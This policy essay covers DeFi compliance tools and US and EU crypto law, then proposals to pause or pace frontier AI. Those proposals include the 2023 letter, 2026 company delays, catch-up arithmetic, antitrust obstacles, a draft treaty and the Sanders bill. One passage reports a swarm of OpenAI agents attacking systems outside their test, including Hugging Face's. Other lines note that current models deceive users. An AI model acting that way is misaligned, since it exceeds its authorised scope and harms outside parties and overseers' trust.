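None of these tools prevents criminals from using contracts without the checks, but some controls still apply wherever the money goes. The issuer of USDC can freeze it inside any contract, and an exchange can examine a coin's history wherever it has been. A thief who wants to pay for something in dollars will usually need an exchange. The tools are a better defence against ordinary fraud than against North Korea, because they are weaker against someone who can wait for years, use a careless exchange in another country, or spend cryptocurrency directly.

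Someone also has to decide who gets approval. Privacy pools reduce this problem because several organisations can publish competing lists of approved deposits for users to choose from. But exchanges decide which lists they accept, and a cautious exchange will probably pick the strictest. A user whose deposit is missing from that list may have done nothing wrong and may not know whom to ask. List providers should have to publish their criteria and hear appeals, as a bank regulator would expect of a company that closed people's accounts.

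The strongest argument against these tools is the risk of surveillance, because identity checks could attach names to many more addresses on a public ledger. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this exposure by showing a service only that a customer meets the rule, but they do not protect against a government that changes the rule. Once every wallet needs a credential, officials could use a software update to add conditions about nationality or political donations. Legal limits on what a credential may check would do more to prevent this than better cryptography.

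Some DeFi supporters object that the tools bring back the intermediaries they wanted to escape. The Bermuda system needs an issuer, an administrator, a custodian who holds the reserves and two or three software companies. But much of DeFi already has people in charge. Charamba, Shum and Arner, in *Building Castles in the Sky?* (2025), point out that founders, core developers and large token holders make the key decisions in many supposedly decentralised systems. They add that when crypto firms fail, both the firms and their customers turn to the courts. So the objection is persuasive for the few services that nobody controls, and much less so for the rest. The objection still raises the question of why anyone would put a fully supervised market on a blockchain. Auer himself acknowledges that a central operator could automate the same work, and that the decentralised version isn't necessarily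 more efficient.

The Pyxtrial team concluded that regulators need staff who understand both cryptoassets and data engineering, and the Commission's consultants found such people scarce. Auer suggests free, open-source monitoring tools, which would let small countries share the work. Hiring vendors is quicker, but they also sell to the companies under supervision, and a regulator without its own experts would have trouble noticing a flaw in their software. The shortage of expertise is probably the easiest problem to solve, since it mostly takes money.

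### The law in the United States and the European Union

The US GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy coins when lawfully ordered to. They must also back their coins fully with cash or similarly safe assets and publish the composition of those reserves every month. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It regulates the issuers and largely leaves alone the DeFi contracts that use their coins.

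Congress has been working on a wider market structure law that would divide oversight of crypto between the two main US market regulators. The House of Representatives passed its version, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025. It would exempt people from registration for activities such as publishing DeFi code, running a node or providing a website that lets users reach a service, but regulators could still pursue them for fraud and manipulation. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own bill in January 2026, while the Senate Banking Committee has handled the part on securities.

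The main dispute over DeFi is about regulating the people who run its websites. In October 2025 Senate Democrats circulated a proposal that would have treated many of them as intermediaries, and the industry reacted furiously. Congress had sided with the industry earlier that year by repealing a rule that would have made some DeFi websites report customers' trades to the tax authorities. Until a market-structure law is in force, developers have to work out their duties from older statutes, including the money-transmitting law that prosecutors used against Roman Storm of Tornado Cash.

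An exemption that depends on giving up control would, like the Tornado Cash ruling, give developers a reason to remove an emergency stop. Legislators could avoid this by letting developers keep a narrow pause that expires after a few days, without treating them as the service's operators.

The EU's main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), has a similar gap. It requires companies that offer crypto services to obtain a licence, but its preamble excludes services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary", a phrase the law does not define. A service with a company, a website and an upgrade key is probably not exempt, though national regulators have to judge each case.

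MiCA also ordered the Commission to report on whether DeFi needs rules of its own. The EU's banking and securities authorities, the EBA and ESMA, contributed a study, *Decentralised Finance (DeFi)*, in January 2025. It estimates that 7.2 million people in the EU use DeFi, but fewer than 15 per cent of them do so regularly. DeFi held only 4 per cent of the value of all cryptoassets worldwide. Because DeFi has roughly a million regular users in the EU at most, the EU can take the time to test these tools before making them compulsory.

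From 10 July 2027, stricter rules against money laundering will prohibit banks and crypto companies in the EU from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that make transactions harder to trace, including through coins designed for anonymity. Companies will also have to manage the risks of transfers to and from wallets that customers control themselves. People may still own such wallets, and the rules do not cover those who only supply the software. It is unclear whether an exchange may accept a withdrawal from a privacy pool when the customer can prove that the money is on a clean list. Regulators could settle that in guidance before the rules apply, and explicitly allowing these withdrawals would give honest users a good reason to choose a privacy pool over an ordinary mixer.

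## The 2023 pause letter and the 2026 proposals to slow AI

Some DeFi services have nobody who can switch them off, but every frontier AI model has an owner while it is in training. A few companies carry out the largest training runs, and any of them could postpone its next one without waiting for a law. Campaigners asked them to do this in 2023, but none did. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the industry should slow down, and two companies delayed some of their work. How long they could continue to delay it depends mostly on how close their rivals are.

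### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, about a week earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

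The request was narrow enough that companies could keep selling and improving their existing models, and most AI research could continue. Laboratories and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every major developer, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange one quickly.

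Verifying the pause would have been difficult, because the letter did not define how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a competitor could not know whether its own training run was larger. A company also cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has done much of the training.

No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have done what the letter asked for a while, but for its own reasons. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk started his own AI company the same year.

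The companies wrote some safety protocols without a pause. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI published its own version in December. But each company wrote its own rules and could change them, which would have been harder with the shared, audited protocols that the letter's signatories wanted.

### From pausing to pacing

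By 2026 some of the people who ran these companies were asking for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic made a public statement on a global slowdown. In early September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought laboratories might have to slow down. He said AI was automating more of the research while methods of monitoring it were becoming less reliable. The same week Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reported that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

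A few days later Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems outside their test, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers to take over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

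Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and committed to it at once. Amodei thought the easiest international agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considered a speed limit on self-improvement much harder to get. But he argued that each side would give up little by accepting one, and compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

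Amodei's competitors responded warmly. Altman agreed the same day and promised to let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", although Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). These responses did not settle how much anyone would slow down. In October, OpenAI was still only promising concrete proposals for pacing "soon", in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

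Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific about legislation. He wants a US law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limits the speed of self-improvement. He also wants the law to pace the frontier: the government would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

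Amodei's proposal is closer to a pause than his language suggests. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But under his rule, a company that could not meet the safety condition would have to stop at the threshold until it could. If no company could meet it, the rule would be a moratorium on frontier development. Supporters of a pause want someone to show that it is safe to continue before development goes any further, while Amodei would require this only once development reaches the threshold.

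His third reason also needs more support than he gives it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

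OpenAI slowed its model development before Amodei's first essay. In early August it stopped some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, after finding that it was much better than earlier models at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of the company's safety policy.

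Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also described the safeguards for release, and OpenAI has since released the model. This fits Amodei's definition of pacing. It is hard to say how long the release was delayed, because outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra.

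Anthropic postponed the main training run (pretraining) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related projects. No particular incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said it would last longer if the safety work was not good enough by January.

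Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period, a small first attempt to limit how fast AI improves itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

Six weeks is a short delay given how fast Anthropic now improves its models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and worked at that speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in almost 1.8 years. It can also keep improving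 its existing models through post-training during the delay. The transfer of 100 people may matter more than the delay if they stay in their new jobs after January.

The delay does not seem to have upset investors. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors punish any restraint.

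### How a rival limits the delay

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says they rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. If rivals do not slow down too, these leads limit how long a slowdown can delay the most capable AI in the world.

Suppose a group of leading companies is 8 months ahead of a rival that normally works at the same speed, and the leaders halve their pace. After 16 months the rival has caught up, because it has made 16 months' worth of progress and the leaders have made only 8. At full speed the leaders would have reached the same level after 8 months, so they have delayed themselves by 8 months.

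The pace they choose makes no difference to that total. Let $L$ be the lead in months and $s$ the leaders' pace as a fraction of full speed. The rival catches up after $T$ months, when

$$T = L + sT, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

The leaders lose $1-s$ months of progress in each month, so their total delay is $(1-s)T = L$.

| Leaders' pace | Rival catches up after | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
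| Full stop | 8 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 32 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 80 months | 8 months |

The pace of a slowdown affects when researchers get the extra time. A full stop gives them 8 months with today's models. A gentle slowdown spreads that time over years, so they can study more capable models while the leading developers are still ahead. Once a rival has caught up, further slowing by the leaders no longer holds back the frontier, and the next dangerous system may come from a less careful developer.

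This makes coordination between US companies valuable. If Anthropic is 3 months ahead of its nearest US competitor, its six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. If all the US companies slowed down together, they could use their lead of 6 to 12 months over their nearest Chinese rival. But Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and the US lead is too short for that if the Chinese rival is equally fast.

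Slowing the rival would help. If a lack of chips holds it to 80 per cent of the leaders' normal speed, leaders who halve their pace stay ahead for about 27 months and delay their own progress by 13 months. If the leaders slow only to 80 per cent, the rival never catches up. This is a good reason for Amodei to combine pacing with limits on chip exports to China, although those limits also make it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

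The calculation also changes if the rival copies the leaders. It may train its models on the answers that theirs give, read their research, or steal their weights. Suppose a share $a$ of the rival's progress is its own work and the rest rises and falls with the leaders' pace. The rival then moves at $a + (1-a)s$, the gap closes at $a(1-s)$ per month, and the total delay becomes

$$\frac{L}{a}$$

If half of the rival's progress comes from copying, an 8-month lead allows a 16-month delay, and a lead of 6 to 12 months allows the year or two that Amodei wants. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, and it would probably fall as the rival catches up, because there would be less left to copy. Theft of a finished model would eliminate the lead at once, so when Anthropic uses part of its delay to protect its weights, it also protects its ability to delay again.

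Copying also raises a problem for Anthropic's long-standing "race to the top" strategy, which is to stay at the frontier so that other companies adopt its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence is not worth the acceleration, because he considers Anthropic's practices inadequate and because a company can set a good example from second place. He is right that the strategy does not require first place, as Amodei says in a footnote. But a company well behind the frontier would have little to delay, and competitors could more easily ignore it.

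### Using the extra time

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He supports pacing now because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

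This account of alignment research is plausible but a little too convenient, because a company can always say that the next model will be more informative than the current one. It also leaves out work that governments could have started in 2023 without stronger models, such as securing data centres, training inspectors and writing rules, all of which take a long time.

Some of the most useful work during a slowdown may happen outside AI companies. The introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self improvement* mentions improving security around biological laboratories as one use of the time. OpenAI's October paper describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help people repair software before attackers have equally good tools. A slowdown would lengthen that window if it also held back the attackers' models, but not if a rival published an equally capable model for anyone to download.

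A delay also gives the public time to decide what it wants, but this would take longer than the delays companies have offered. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. A legislature starting from scratch could not pass a law of that kind in six weeks or eight months. A short delay could still help near the end, when a bill exists and legislators need to know what the newest models can do.

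One objection is that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so developers can make a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose that each year the chips available to a company double and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result. A company that waits a year can then start with a training run that is effectively four times as large. After a six-week delay, the run would be only about 17 per cent larger, so this objection hardly applies to Anthropic.

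The jump is a more serious concern after a longer pause, but people sometimes overstate it. The company would have reached the larger run by that date even without a pause. However, it would lose the model in between, which might have revealed a problem while it was still manageable. The jump would also be smaller than these figures imply if a pause discouraged investment in chips, or if researchers need large experiments to improve their algorithms. A pause could reduce the jump further by limiting the size of the first runs afterwards.

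### Counting the cost of delay in lives

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, slowing down will lead to many preventable deaths.

An extreme case shows how to compare the two sides. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose advanced AI would either end all deaths or kill everyone, and let $p$ be the chance that it kills everyone. Waiting a year costs the lives of 0.75 per cent of people now alive. To make up for that, the year has to reduce $p$ by about

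$$0.0075 \times (1-p)$$

If $p$ is small, the required reduction is about 0.75 percentage points. If $p$ is 20 per cent, it is 0.6 points, because the people who die during the delay had a smaller chance of being saved. For an 8-month delay, the required reduction is about two-thirds as large. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, it also falls by about half.

Whether a delay passes this test depends heavily on the initial risk. Suppose each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Someone who puts the initial risk at 20 per cent expects the first year to remove 2 percentage points, well above the 0.6 needed, and should want to wait about ten years. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent expects the first year to remove only half a point, too little to justify even that year. People can therefore disagree about a pause even if they agree about the value of safety research.

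The test excludes people not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if future generations count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive now and reaches very different conclusions. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

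A pause at that late stage lets researchers test the actual system they are worried about. However, it assumes that a dangerous model is reasonably safe inside the company. That assumption already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. People can stop at any time and keep the income they have gained. They should stop when

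$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the annual risk, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at income $c$. Here $g/\delta$ is 10. Jones starts with $v$ at about 6, and it rises as people get richer, because extra spending adds less to their lives and they have more to lose.

In the model, how long people should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income fades as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make their incomes 55 times higher but carry a one in three chance of extinction. In a standard version of the model where the benefit fades faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

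A pause for safety research would be valuable in this model if it lowered the annual risk. If it halved the risk to 0.5 per cent, the more cautious people could use AI for 11 years and triple their incomes, at a total risk of about 5 per cent. Jones also finds that people would accept much higher risks if AI reduced ordinary deaths, because they would then be weighing the risk to their lives against the chance of living longer. But Jones treats the annual risk as known, and the main reason for wanting more time is that nobody knows it.

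Jones has also argued for spending money on safety instead of delaying AI. US agencies value preventing one death at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about 100,000 dollars per person, more than the country's annual output per head. Even a much smaller risk would justify far more spending on safety. A government could increase that spending even if it found a pause impossible.

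### Speed and coordination

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, opposes slowing down. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in September to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use for training, so he has an interest in speed. His advice makes sense for a technology whose faults people can fix as they appear, because delay would postpone the benefits without protecting anyone, but less so when the worst outcome is irreversible. Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little and could make AI much safer.

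Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the University of Oxford, identifies coordination as the obstacle. The leads that companies hold over their rivals support her view. A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but only for as long as it can lose ground without falling too far behind. A slowdown of close to a year would require the US companies to act together, and a much longer one would probably require China to take part. Short delays may still help by showing that a company keeps its promises, which could make others more willing to reciprocate.

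### Antitrust law and the charge of self-interest

US companies cannot simply agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like one. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of making such an agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed, which takes more than public praise for a rival's essay.

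Safety is a weaker defence in an antitrust case than it may seem. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work could endanger the public, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down on safety grounds would be making a similar argument.

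AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a federal antitrust agency, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

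Most antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. But many of the experts wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies suggest.

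That room probably covers shared testing methods, incident reports and security standards. It is much less likely to cover a joint decision about when to train the next model, the kind of agreement that would let US companies use their combined lead. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. This is true but does not help much with a joint slowdown.

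Congress could avoid the problem by setting the speed limit itself, because a company that obeys a statute does not need an agreement with its competitors. A statute would also answer part of Ferguson's complaint, since legislators would choose the limits, which an exemption would leave to companies. The administration has shown little interest in such a law, and so far has been more open to inspecting AI companies than to slowing them down. In September, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. The White House later signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, supports steps similar to embedded evaluators.

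The administration was already suspicious in October 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar charge after Amodei's first essay, saying it would concentrate power with Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, objects to letting a few firms write the rules for everyone.

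Anthropic has a commercial interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slowed all companies equally would preserve Anthropic's lead. Embedded evaluators and audits would also take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's.

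But a capability threshold would work against the leading company, which would reach it first and have to wait for its safeguards while the others caught up. Amodei also opposes some of what a company seeking regulatory capture would normally want. He says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Such statements are easy to make, so the bills that Anthropic lobbies for are better evidence of what it wants.

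Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he does not conclude that the industry should develop AI as fast as it can. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Legislators could meet his objection, and much of Gomez's, by setting the thresholds themselves, exempting developers far below the frontier, and letting someone who would not profit from lifting a halt decide when to lift it.

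## Treaties and bills that would prohibit frontier AI training

A company that slows down alone can lose its lead within months. People who want a halt lasting years or decades therefore want governments to require one in every country that could build a frontier model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a rule and drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

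The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen draft articles and gives numerical values for most of the important limits. Scher and his colleagues think a superintelligence with the wrong goals could plausibly wipe out humanity, so they accept sacrifices that governments would currently refuse. They admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

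### What the draft treaty prohibits

Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. A run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the training code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not give any of them more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training.

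The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the limit low to allow for error and for better algorithms.

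Other plans set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that specify a number. The thresholds at which they would prohibit training differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

The MIRI draft would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to move it to a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. The limit is 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the prohibited amount of training. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would still own their chips and could run permitted models on them remotely.

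| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | When authorities would register such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column comes from an appendix to the draft and conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. The appendix is more realistic. Most chips are in a few very large data centres, so authorities could secure most of them quickly and spend much longer on the rest.

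Because developers could use better algorithms to get around the compute limit, the draft also restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips, and training a model across many small sites. Medical AI and other specialised systems would be exempt. Each country would set its own penalties for researchers who broke the rules. Inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics and track where they work now. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

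The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, which is a serious flaw because either power could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspection article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. With two council members, that rule would let each of them inspect the other.

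If the council found a country in breach, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the hardware. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

The treaty would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, but they do not include these conditions in the treaty text. The treaty as written is therefore a ban, although they describe it as a halt.

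### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with similar aims in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance.

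Both definitions depend on what a finished system can do, so a company might not know it was breaking the law until it had done so. A second part of the bill, which is easier to apply, would immediately pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations, ten times the MIRI limit. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

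This end condition gives the president a lot of influence. The president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Current models sometimes deceive their users, so a strict reading could outlaw products people use every day. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but that would be true only if the department defined deception narrowly.

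Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors justify the pause partly by quoting the industry's own promises. OpenAI, for example, had said it would "halt further development" if it could no longer operate its technology safely.

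Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some people in the industry object to a compulsory national pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bill tells the government to seek agreements abroad, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching them. The pause could still be useful if the new department wrote good rules in those months, or if China took it as a sign that the United States would keep an agreement.

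### Whether anyone would notice a breach

In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, John Villasenor of the Brookings think tank objected that breaches would be almost impossible to detect without a whistleblower. This was a reasonable objection to the letter because it proposed no inspections.

In July 2025, Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford concluded that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, though much of the equipment still had to be developed and installed. The methods they describe include inspectors and cameras in data centres, visits to chip factories, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers.

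Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with human extinction, divide enforcement into three tasks for authorities: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips.

#### Keeping monitored chips compliant

Inspectors would start by counting the chips in a declared data centre and installing cameras that reveal tampering. They would measure the power the chips draw and the data passing between them. The operator would declare what each group of chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on other machines to see whether the results matched.

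Network traffic can help inspectors tell whether chips are training a large model or running an existing one. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and repeatedly exchange their changes to the model's weights. Groups that only answer users' questions have little to send one another. Inspectors could therefore connect the groups with slow cables, which would let a company run existing models but make a large training run very inefficient.

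*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) calls research on these methods early-stage and says they might fail if developers get better at training over slow connections. Chips that report on their own work would be more convenient, but their owner may be a government with the time and skill to tamper with them. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

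Governments must build such tools before they can have a pause that lets people keep using AI without an inspector in every data centre. A cruder pause could start sooner, because inspectors can switch off a data centre they can't monitor and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback. But it would also cut off hospitals, businesses and everyone else who uses those chips, so few governments would choose it unless they were very frightened. Building the tools early would make a pause less disruptive, so governments would be more likely to agree to one.

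The draft is already partly outdated. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. AI companies now use their models to build the next generation, so a treaty signed today would also have to monitor how models are used. Inspectors would need to distinguish a model that is improving a training algorithm from one that is writing ordinary software, and they couldn't do that with power meters and slow cables.

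#### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to monitor because so few companies can make them. Production has several chokepoints:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.
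- TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor to this memory.

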